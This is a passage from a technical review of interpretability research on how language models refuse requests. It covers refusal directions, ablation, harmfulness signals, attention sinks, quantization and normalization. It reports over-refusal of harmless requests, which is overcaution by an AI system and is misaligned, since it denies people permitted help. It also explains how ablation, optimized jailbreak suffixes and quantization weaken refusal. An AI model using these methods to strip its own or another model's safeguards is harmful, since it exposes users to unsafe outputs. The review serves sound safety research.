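Although these directions are rather different, adding them had very similar effects on refusal rates. The test set contained 200 prompts, chosen so that each model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones before any direction was added. In Gemma, each of the eleven directions raised refusal to at least 92 percent for harmful prompts and 93 percent for benign ones. The wording of the refusals differed. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals stressing that it was not a person, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

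Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control knob, but at these strengths the model refuses almost everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ in effect. One clear exception was the direction from incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which had essentially no effect and left refusal at 50 percent for harmful prompts and 47 percent for benign ones.

When ablated, however, most directions computed from a single category reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed set of harmful prompts. In Gemma, ten of the eleven reversed 4 percent or less. Ablating a direction computed from prompts of all eleven categories reversed 81 percent in Gemma, 70 percent in Llama and 87 percent in Qwen.

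Directions can be nearly interchangeable when added but not when ablated. Suppose each category's direction has a cosine of 0.7 with one common direction, and the remaining parts are unrelated. Any two categories' directions then have a cosine of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other, which is in the middle of the measured range. Adding any one of them with length 10 moves an activation 7 units along the common direction, which may be enough to cause refusal. But if an activation's refusal component lies entirely along the common direction, ablating one category's direction removes only 49 percent of it. Averaging all eleven directions cancels most of the unrelated parts, so the average has a cosine of 0.96 with the common direction, and ablating it removes 91 percent.

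Joad and colleagues found more direct evidence for a common core using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. A small set of features was active across refusal categories, and a larger set was specific to a style or topic. However, their ablation results are not all consistent. They write that ablating one safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while ablating the same direction reversed only 2 to 14 percent of refusals in the mixed test.

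Some of the difference between categories may also come from topic. Most of the eleven directions were computed using the same pool of benign prompts, so a direction computed from hate speech will reflect its subject matter as well as the refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a set, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model should decline for lack of knowledge, and another for a real private person's number, which it should decline for safety. Each of these has a near-identical control that the model should answer. The study used three models, plus a version of each that the researchers had trained on both kinds of refusal.

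With topic and format matched, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than most of the values in Joad and colleagues, although it comes from the layer where the two directions agree most. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each unit-length direction lies along the line midway between the two. That figure adds no new evidence because it follows from the cosine $c$:

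$$\text{shared part} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of 0.71 by this measure.

In a transfer test, a classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50 percent. Safety refusals therefore seem to rely more on the component the two kinds share, and knowledge refusals more on a component specific to them.

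The specific reasons for refusing appear late in the network. Son and colleagues tracked the component specific to knowledge refusals and found that the two kinds of refusal stayed close together through most of the network, then separated sharply in the last layers. In those layers, the common direction favoured words like "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available. They describe refusal as a commitment the model makes first and gives reasons for later. This fits the stylistic differences Joad and colleagues saw when steering.

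### Cones and independent directions

All these directions come from averaging over prompts. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by optimization, in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A direction had to cause refusal when added and prevent it when ablated, and ablating it had to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. With these directions, the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy was on average 40 percent smaller than with difference-in-means directions. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore came from how they found the direction, and refusal can be removed without it.

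The same kind of search can look for a whole region of working directions. Given perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, a cone is the set of their combinations with non-negative weights:

$$\left\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all } 0\right\}$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked them by sampling 256 directions from each. More of the samples worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

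Perpendicular directions can be part of the same mechanism, because a direction can have indirect effects through later layers. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, activations in later layers had less of the difference-in-means direction too. Ablating the difference-in-means direction likewise reduced the perpendicular one. Without such indirect effects, the cone would seem to rule out a single common direction. The squared cosines between one direction and five perpendicular ones add up to at most 1, so at least one edge of the cone must have a squared cosine of 0.2 or less, and ablating that edge would remove at most 20 percent of the common component.

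For this reason, they introduced a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer. Several directions approximately met this criterion and still controlled refusal, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together reduced refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Ablating difference-in-means directions from several layers together reduced refusal no more than ablating one did, which suggests that they mostly represent the same thing.

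This is good evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that models normally use all of them. An optimizer that can adjust thousands of coordinates may find a direction that disrupts refusal even if activations never vary along it on ordinary prompts. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized text suffixes that reduced the activations' alignment with one independent direction. The suffixes led to compliance in 36 percent of cases, about the same rate as ablating the direction. But the search for suffixes also rewarded compliance directly, so the reduced alignment may not have caused the compliance. Wollschläger and colleagues also used the difference-in-means direction to produce the example replies that guided the search for every other direction, so the directions may be less distinct than they look.

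### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A refusal direction could also mix the model's assessment that a request is harmful with its decision to decline, since the two usually occur together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last token of the template. The model has access to the whole request at both tokens. Zhao and colleagues explain that they made this comparison because models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing.

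Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the average difference between the two groups can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They formed one cluster from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to. At the last token of the request, answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful cluster, and refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, both kinds of exception were closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. Activations therefore seem to group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template.

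Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2, a harmfulness direction computed at the end of the request has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so to distinguish their effects, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

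The test shows that the two directions do different things, but it also raises doubts about what the refusal direction represents. "No" answers the question here, so the model isn't declining anything. When a reader pointed this out, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction seems to directly elicit words that mean refusal, and that models may not represent "declining to answer" as a broader concept. If so, excluding the last fifth of the layers, as Arditi and colleagues did, may not rule out directions that mainly affect word choice.

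The separation also helps explain some failures of refusal. For some prompts designed to get around refusal, Zhao and colleagues found a strong harmfulness signal at the end of the request but a weak refusal signal at the end of the template. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75 percent of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after further training made the model accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that attacks suppress both before the model starts its reply.

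These results are a problem for the idea that refusal fails because activations leave their usual range. The harmful requests that models answered in the clustering test were plainly worded, and at each token their activations were closer to one familiar cluster than to the other. This doesn't prove the activations were in range, since they could still have been far from both clusters. But the result doesn't require unusual activations, because a weak link between recognizing harm and refusing would be enough to explain it.

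Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This seems to conflict with the low cosine similarities that Joad and colleagues found between refusal directions from different categories, but their eleven categories include many refusals unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues also average over all the prompts in each category, so some of the variation in topic and harmfulness may remain at the template tokens.

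### Redundancy and the written chain of thought

A refusal signal present in many layers is hard to locate by removing it from one. Arditi and colleagues ablate their direction at every layer, so their experiment can't show which layers matter. Difference-in-means directions from several layers work no better than one, which suggests that they are copies of a single signal. Other parts of the mechanism may be backups. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which are refusal features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones. If disabling one feature changes nothing, a backup may have taken over.

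Reasoning models may have another backup for refusal, because they write a chain of thought before they answer, and that text becomes part of the input for everything that follows. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They steered the model away from refusal while keeping, removing or regenerating the chain of thought.

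| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Original | 39% |
| Direction from the end of the chain of thought | Original | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the request | None | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Regenerated under steering | 94% |
| None | Text from the steered run | 48% |

When the model was steered but kept its original chain of thought, it still refused more than half of the requests. Removing the chain of thought raised compliance to 70 percent, and nearly all of the refusals disappeared when the model also wrote its reasoning under steering. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the text. The last row is the clearest evidence, because the activations are not altered there and the text alone changes the outcome in almost half of the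 cases.

The 70 percent figure is harder to interpret. The published comparison does not include the unsteered model without a chain of thought, so some of the increase could come from removing a stage the model normally goes through. The steered results also vary by layer, and the figures given are the highest across layers. The result comes from one small model, and Yang and colleagues did not test which parts of the reasoning matter. In the unsteered examples they read, the model gave ethical reasons that were missing from the steered ones, but they did not check whether this holds generally.

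### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, seem to contradict all of this. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found no linear subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that captures only safety. If safety has no directions of its own, it is hard to see how refusal could have one direction or five.

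Most of their experiments, however, are about weights. They compared a base model with its safety-trained version and found the directions in which the weights had changed the most. Later training on harmful examples did not change the weights along those directions more than training on mathematics did. Keeping only the part of an update that lay along these directions made mathematics training more effective and harmful training more harmful than keeping a random part of the same size. When the training data mixed the two, removing these directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Weight changes along these directions seem to have a large effect whatever the training data. These results concern how models change during training, and refusal in a finished model could still depend on a specific activation direction.

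One experiment does concern activations. Ponkshe and colleagues passed 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models. For each set, they found the perpendicular directions that account for most of the activations' squared length. With the directions of two sets as the columns of matrices $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ the number of columns in each, the overlap is

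$$\frac{\|Q_V^\top Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. It was above chance for every pair, and sometimes higher between mathematics and harmful prompts than between the two harmful sets.

This measure can miss a refusal direction completely. Suppose harmless activations are spread evenly between (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and harmful ones between (−10, 1) and (10, 1). The first coordinate accounts for at least 97 percent of the squared length in both sets, so their dominant directions coincide and the overlap is 1. Yet the second coordinate separates the two sets perfectly, and difference-in-means would find it. One would also expect high overlap from anisotropy, since a few large coordinates that all texts share can dominate the squared length. The experiment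 also used the last token the model generated, whereas refusal studies mostly use tokens before the reply.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a single direction can control whether a model refuses even though the broader knowledge and skills that make a model safe or harmful have no directions used only for them. The study also shows that harmful prompts produce activations in much the same dominant subspace as mathematics problems, so a coarse check of whether activations are in their usual range would probably not flag those prompts.

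### Layers and token positions

The studies disagree about how many refusal directions there are, but they agree fairly well that interventions on refusal work best in the middle of the network. In Llama 3 8B, Joad and colleagues chose layer 12 and the marker that ends the user's turn as the best place to ablate, as did Arditi and colleagues. In Qwen 7B, both groups chose the last template token, but Joad and colleagues chose layer 14 and Arditi and colleagues chose layer 17. Son and colleagues found that the directions for knowledge and safety refusals are most alike between a quarter and half of the way through the network, and that the last layers mainly add the reasons for refusing.

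Some of this agreement is due to method. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers in advance. Also, the best layer for an intervention isn't necessarily the layer that determines whether the model refuses. An added vector stays in the residual stream, where all later blocks can read it, so adding it in the middle layers affects more blocks than adding it near the end.

Information about harm is present at the end of the request, and the refusal signal is strongest at the template tokens that follow, so the model must move the information from one to the other. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that add most to the refusal direction at the last template token. These heads normally attend to the request. When the researchers appended a string of text optimized to prevent refusal, the heads attended to that string instead, and the component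 along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length did not have this effect. They studied only one model and one such string, but the result shows that refusal in that model depends on where a few heads attend. Massive activations are mostly on the first token, far from the template tokens, so if refusal relies on them, it most likely does so through attention.

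## Whether refusal relies on outlier dimensions and attention sinks

A refusal direction found by difference-in-means is the gap between two averages, so a coordinate with the same large value in every prompt has no effect on it. But many outlier dimensions vary from prompt to prompt, and with a limited number of prompts some of that variation remains in the estimate. If a coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$ and each class has $n$ prompts, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of

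$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Suppose an outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 20 and each class has 32 prompts. The difference between the class means then has noise of about 5 in that coordinate. If the real refusal signal lies in other coordinates and has a length of 4, the estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.62 with the true one. With 128 prompts per class, as in the study by Arditi and colleagues, the noise falls to 2.5 and the cosine rises to 0.85.

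Standardizing helps because it measures each coordinate in units of its own standard deviation. The outlier's noise drops from 5 to 0.25, the same as in every other coordinate. If the signal of 4 consists of 100 coordinates that each shift by 0.4 and have a standard deviation of 0.2, its length becomes 20. But low-variance coordinates now add as much noise as the outlier does, and all 4,096 coordinates together add about 16. Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates by multiplying activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. This matters when several outlier dimensions rise and fall together, because standardizing alone would count their shared variation several times.

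Directional ablation can also be misleading when the estimated refusal direction includes an outlier dimension. Suppose an activation has a value of 60 in the outlier dimension and 4 along the true refusal direction, and the estimated unit vector has 0.6 in the outlier dimension and 0.8 along the true direction. The projection is 39.2, so ablation changes the refusal component from 4 to about −27. The model may well stop refusing, but only because ablation pushed that component far below zero.

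Even if the refusal direction is estimated exactly and has a large component in an outlier dimension, refusal may not depend on that dimension, which may only respond to a difference in topic or style between the two sets of prompts. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate the outlier part of the direction and the rest of it separately.

### Where refusal directions put their weight

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a single coordinate accounted for 59 percent of the activation variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the largest share was 1.4 percent. Yet ablating OLMo-3's refusal direction lowered its refusal rate on the study's test requests from 25 percent to 0, so refusal can depend on a direction even when no coordinate dominates the variance.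 OLMo-3 could still have a large but nearly constant coordinate, which would add little variance.

In models with a dominant coordinate, Reblitz-Richardson standardizes before comparing directions. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, this reduced the refusal direction's cosine with a direction for harm from 0.57 to 0.49, and with a direction for moral content unrelated to harm from 0.22 to 0.13. Reblitz-Richardson also reports that activations vary unusually little along the refusal directions in OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS, which rank in the lowest tenth of a set of comparison directions. This is weak evidence against refusal relying on outlier dimensions, because OLMo-3 has no dominant coordinate for the refusal direction to load on, and in GPT-OSS standardizing would hide such a loading.

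Anisotropy also affects how to read cosines between refusal directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along perpendicular axes. At the template token where the model is about to reply, the ratio was only 9 to 15 in all four models studied, compared with more than 33 at ordinary content tokens in the three dense ones. Unrelated directions often look similar in such a narrow space. In OLMo-3, one random pair in twenty had a cosine above 0.41, and in Llama the same threshold was 0.51. The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between categories of refusal are therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they would be if activations used thousands of dimensions equally.

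In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) examined the coordinates of the refusal direction in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. Most of the coordinates' values followed a bell curve around zero. The number of outliers ranged from one in Phi-4-mini to eight in Qwen3-4B, and these need not be the coordinates in which activations are largest. Ablating only the largest 51 to 54 percent of the direction's coordinates, which hold 95 percent of its squared length, had 97 to 102 percent of the effect on compliance that ablating the full direction had. Ablating only the remaining coordinates had at most 15 percent of that effect.

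Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal aligns with a sparse set of coordinates, but the squared length of their refusal directions appears to be spread across coordinates much as it would be in a random direction. If the coordinates of a vector follow a normal distribution, the largest 55 percent of them hold 95 percent of the squared length, and the largest 12 percent hold half. In the refusal directions, about 10 percent hold half. It is also unsurprising that the small coordinates alone fail to suppress refusal, because they hold only 5 to 10 percent of the squared length and so remove only about that share of the refusal component.

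As another control, Siu and colleagues randomly rotated the refusal direction and ablated the largest coordinates of the rotated direction, which had little effect. But a randomly rotated direction is a random direction, so ablating all of it would probably have had little effect too. These experiments are better evidence for a dense refusal direction than for one that depends on outliers. The top tenth of coordinates, which includes all the outliers, kept at most about half of the steering effect, so a defence that clamps a few extreme coordinates would leave much of the signal intact.

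### Masking and removing massive activations

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on safety data and measured refusal while masking part of the first token's input to attention. The mask set the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm weights to zero. They applied it either only when testing the finished model or during fine-tuning as well. A lower SORRY-Bench score means the model fulfilled fewer unsafe instructions, and a higher XSTest score is better.

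| Coordinates masked | SORRY-Bench, mask at test only | XSTest, mask at test only | SORRY-Bench, mask in fine-tuning | XSTest, mask in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 66 | | |
| 10% | 3.2 | 67 | 3.0 | 69 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 68 | 2.2 | 70 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 74 | 2.7 | 68 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 74 | 1.7 | 71 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 80 | 10.5 | 70 |

Without retraining, no mask changed the SORRY-Bench score by more than half a point, or about two of its 440 instructions. The XSTest score rose by almost 14 points, which Shi and colleagues attribute to less over-refusal. If these results are taken at face value, the model doesn't need the first token's massive activation to refuse harmful requests, and may over-refuse because of it.

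In the safety tests, however, the mask acts only at the layer where the massive activation first appears, so attention in later layers can still use the large values. If that is layer 7, as the paper's definition implies, the mask changes attention before the layer's MLP has produced the massive activation. Masking all coordinates at every later layer damages the model's general abilities far more, but Shi and colleagues did not report how this affects refusal.

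The jump to 10.5 is also hard to interpret. During fine-tuning, the full mask wiped the first token's attention input at every layer after the massive activation appears, but during the safety test it was wiped at only one. This mismatch between training and testing could damage refusal whatever the role of massive activations. In a version fine-tuned on mathematics, the full mask also lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 15 percent, compared with 20 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

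A more informative test would measure refusal after replacing massive activations with their average over many texts, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did in Llama 2 without losing accuracy. If the model still refused, the massive activations would matter to refusal only as constants. If it stopped refusing but kept its other abilities, refusal would depend on small variations in those activations.

Massive activations might also make a model's behaviour more stable. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a very large coordinate keeps the inputs of an MLP's neurons far from the points where they switch on or off. If a neuron switches where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, the activation's distance from that boundary is

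$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

and a large coordinate of $x$ usually increases it. Small changes elsewhere in the activation then switch fewer neurons. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest coordinates reduced the share of next-token predictions that survived an adversarial change to the input from 6.6 percent to 1.0 percent. Zeroing six random coordinates left it at 6.1 percent.

These experiments used next-token prediction and image classification, so they don't test refusal. Zeroing also halved Pythia's accuracy on unaltered text, which makes it hard to tell lost robustness from general damage. The theory leaves out normalization and attention, the two parts of a language model most affected by massive activations.

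### Attention sinks and attention to the request

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, studied sinks in models that lose their ability to refuse through further training on harmful examples. For each attention head $h$, they compute a sink value $\alpha_h$, the average attention that other tokens give to the sink token. They then compare this value on two kinds of text, harmful requests followed by harmful answers and harmful requests followed by refusals:

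$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

About half of the heads have a positive difference. In a model trained with an existing defence, the number of these heads rose from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the training data rose from 0 to 50 percent. Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the study, has 1,024 heads, so in a model of that size an increase of 27 is under 3 percent of all heads. Harmful responses also became more common as the harmful share grew, but neither increase necessarily caused the other.

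Liu and colleagues disabled attention heads, which could have shown whether those heads matter for refusal, but they contradict themselves about the result. They write in the figure caption that disabling heads with a positive difference suppresses harmful behaviour, but in the text that doing so increases it.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows with every positive $d_h$, and report improvements over existing defences of 5.9 percent on the BeaverTails safety test and 11.25 percent on HarmBench. The penalty intervenes on sinks, but computing it requires the model to process harmful answers and refusals at every step, and the resulting gradients could also teach it to separate the two in other ways. The difference $d_h$ may also partly reflect length, because tokens early in a text have fewer other tokens to attend to, and refusals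 are often short. Applying a similar penalty to another attention statistic would show whether the improvement is specific to sinks. Even a clear result would show how refusal breaks down during training, but not whether a finished model uses sinks to refuse.

Another group of studies measures how much attention reaches the harmful request. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) divides the attention the request receives when other text surrounds it by the attention it receives alone. In Gemma 2 9B, optimizing a suffix to prevent refusal lowered the median ratio from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The suffix stayed the same length, so extra text can't explain the drop. The ratio also fell with two other kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal).

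Hu and colleagues then divided attention scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax, which concentrates attention on the tokens that already receive the most. Attacks succeeded less often. The researchers acknowledge that this could happen because the model notices the request again and refuses, or because it focuses on the surrounding text and misses the request. Sinks make the result harder to interpret, because if the rescaling includes the first token, it can reduce attention to the request. For example, if a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the first token, 0.15 to the request and 0.05 to the suffix, a temperature of 0.5 changes these weights to about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004. The study does not measure attention to sinks, so it can't show whether the lost attention goes there or to the suffix.

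Attention to a request can fall without an optimized suffix. *DETAM* (2025) compares the same jailbreak prompts under two system prompts, one asking for a helpful assistant and the other for a safe one. In the five attention heads most sensitive to jailbreaks, the harmful request received less attention under the helpful prompt. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports a related result for activations, in which a classifier missed some jailbreaks at the final token but detected harm at the original request in every case where the researchers could locate that request in the prompt. Both results are correlational, but they fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can encode harm at the request without refusing.

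Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to come mostly from heads that attend to the request. Reblitz-Richardson ranked heads by how much they add to the refusal direction. Each of the top seven gave at least 95 percent of its attention to instruction and content tokens, which leaves little for a sink in the template. One lower-ranked head gave only 2 percent to those tokens. Sinks could still matter indirectly by absorbing attention from other heads harmlessly.

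### Refusal under low-precision arithmetic

Outliers cause most of the error when a system stores activations in few bits, so quantization, as this rounding is called, gives researchers another way to test whether refusal depends on them. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the keys and values that a model keeps in memory for earlier tokens. They call each coordinate of a key or value vector a channel. If a whole layer shares one scale, the channel with the widest range $R$ sets the rounding step for all of them. With $b$ bits, the step is

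$$\frac{R}{2^b - 1}$$

If channels share one 4-bit scale and the widest has a range of 120, the step size is 8. A channel with values from −2 to 2 is then rounded to only one or two distinct values. With its own scale, that channel would have a step size of 0.27 and keep most of its detail.

Xu and colleagues use this difference to find out where refusal lies. In each model, they pick the layer where rounding alone turns the most refusals into compliance, then measure how much separate scales help:

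$$1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{refusals lost with a shared scale}}$$

The score should be close to 1 if refusal uses ordinary channels, because separate scales should restore it, and close to 0 if refusal uses outlier channels, which a shared scale already represents well. Five of the nine main models, including Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, scored above 0.7. The other four, from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Yi families, scored between 0.3 and 0.7. So in most of these models, outliers seem to damage refusal by making the rounding too coarse for the channels that refusal uses.

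This is the closest to a direct test of whether refusal relies on outliers, but it tests channels of keys and values, which are linear combinations of residual-stream coordinates. Separate scales also reduce the rounding error that affects every other ability, so a high score shows that finer rounding restores refusal but doesn't identify channels that serve refusal in particular.

The damage is sometimes fairly specific to refusal. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B lost 15 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90 percent, but its perplexity was already about 1,800 times higher than normal at 6 bits, so the whole model had broken down. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern at 3 bits, losing only 1.7 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose to 31. At 2 bits, Yi 9B complied with 55 percent of the unsafe XSTest prompts it had previously refused,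 but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2 to 85 percent, so it had lost the ability to tell the two apart more than the tendency to refuse.

To explain cases like Mistral 7B, Xu and colleagues compare the energy (squared size) per dimension in the refusal subspace with the average over all dimensions. If refusal directions have a hundredth of the average energy, the same rounding noise is a hundred times larger there relative to the signal. Perplexity depends on the whole activation, so it may hardly change. This would explain how refusal can fail before perplexity rises much, even if refusal doesn't rely on outlier dimensions.

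Refusal can also change when developers round a model's weights. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 37 percent of harmful medical requests at 16-bit precision and 31 percent at 4 bits, although its accuracy on medical questions barely changed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tests whether such changes come from the size of the rounding error or from its particular pattern.

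Kaya compared 4-bit versions of small models with versions containing artificial errors that matched the quantization error in size. The mirrored error is the quantization error with its sign reversed. The random errors either shuffle the quantization error within small groups of weights or replace it with Gaussian noise. The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points. Qwen continued replies whose opening words already complied, while Llama answered jailbreak prompts from scratch.

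| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, another 4-bit method | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M, another 4-bit method | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The same kind of rounding made Llama less compliant and the other model more compliant. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, although individual ones moved Llama's compliance up or down by as much as 7 points. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the error, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance of a given size weakens refusal. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

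Kaya's comparison with AWQ bears on outliers, although Kaya did not set out to test them. AWQ gives extra protection to weights that multiply large activations. If poor handling of outliers caused the shifts, AWQ should remove them in both models. It removed the shift in Llama but left most of it in Qwen. The Q4_K_M versions, which Kaya built without data on activations, showed no significant shift in either model.

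Kaya also measured how each version changed the activations' projection on the refusal direction. A lower projection should make a model comply more. The default 4-bit version of Qwen fit this pattern, lowering the projection by 0.80 and complying more, but one version with Gaussian noise lowered it by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. Across 15 versions of Qwen, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 and not statistically significant. In Llama it was −0.54 across 14 versions, but the version with twice the real error had the largest drop in compliance even though its projection fell.

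## How norm and angle affect what later layers read

Because of RMSNorm, a block's input reflects the size of an activation's refusal component relative to the rest of the activation. An intervention can therefore weaken the refusal signal without changing the refusal component, by making the rest of the activation larger. It can also change what happens several layers later without changing the next block's input.

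### Changing only the scale

Suppose an intervention multiplies an activation $h$ by a positive factor $\beta$. RMSNorm cancels the factor, so the next block gets the same input as before and adds the same output $o$. The residual stream then contains

$$\beta h + o = \beta\left(h + \frac{o}{\beta}\right)$$

The next RMSNorm cancels the $\beta$ outside the brackets but not the one inside. If $\beta$ is 2, the block's output is half as large relative to the activation as it normally would be. For example, an output perpendicular to $h$ and 30 percent as long normally turns the activation by 17 degrees. The same output turns a doubled activation by 9 degrees and a halved one by 31.

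Making activations longer affects refusal differently depending on when it happens. If activations at the template tokens become longer before the model has written its refusal signal there, the signal ends up weaker, because the attention heads add the same amount to a longer vector. If they become longer after the signal is in place, what later blocks write changes it less.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly undid what the previous one added to the stream in five of the seven families of open models they studied, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2. The additions of neighbouring layers in these five families had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and stronger additions were corrected more strongly. But the correcting layer receives a normalized input, so it can't adjust to a change in the activation's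 overall scale. By the formula above, doubling an activation just before the correction should leave more of the earlier addition in place. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that these corrections help explain why steering often requires very large vectors.

For small changes, the derivative of RMSNorm shows how much gets through. *Chaos in reason* (2026) writes it out without the learned weights. When a small vector $\delta$ is added to $x$, the normalized activation changes by approximately

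$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left(\delta - \frac{\langle x, \delta\rangle}{\|x\|^2}\,x\right)$$

The part of the added vector $\delta$ that points along the activation $x$ disappears, and the rest shrinks in proportion to the norm of $x$. A vector of fixed length therefore has less effect where activations are longer, usually in later layers. In Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model, the average norm rises from 26 at layer 2 to 132 at layer 28 (Tuomi, 2026, *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*). A perpendicular vector of length 26 would turn an average activation by 45 degrees at layer 2, but only 11 degrees at layer 28.

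Normalization can limit the effect of even a trained steering vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that a vector added at layer 24 helped less than those at neighbouring layers. Training a vector to act just after layer 25's first normalization step removed most of the difference. Division by the norm may not be the only reason, since training could compensate for it by making the vector longer. The learned weights of that normalization step might also shrink the coordinates that produce the vector's effect.

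### Adding an unrelated vector

Now suppose an intervention adds a vector that has nothing to do with refusal. Let the activation have norm $\mu$ and a cosine of $\cos\theta$ with the refusal direction $\hat r$. The added vector has length $c\mu$ and is perpendicular to both the activation and $\hat r$. The projection on $\hat r$ remains $\mu\cos\theta$, but the norm grows to $\mu\sqrt{1+c^2}$. The new cosine is

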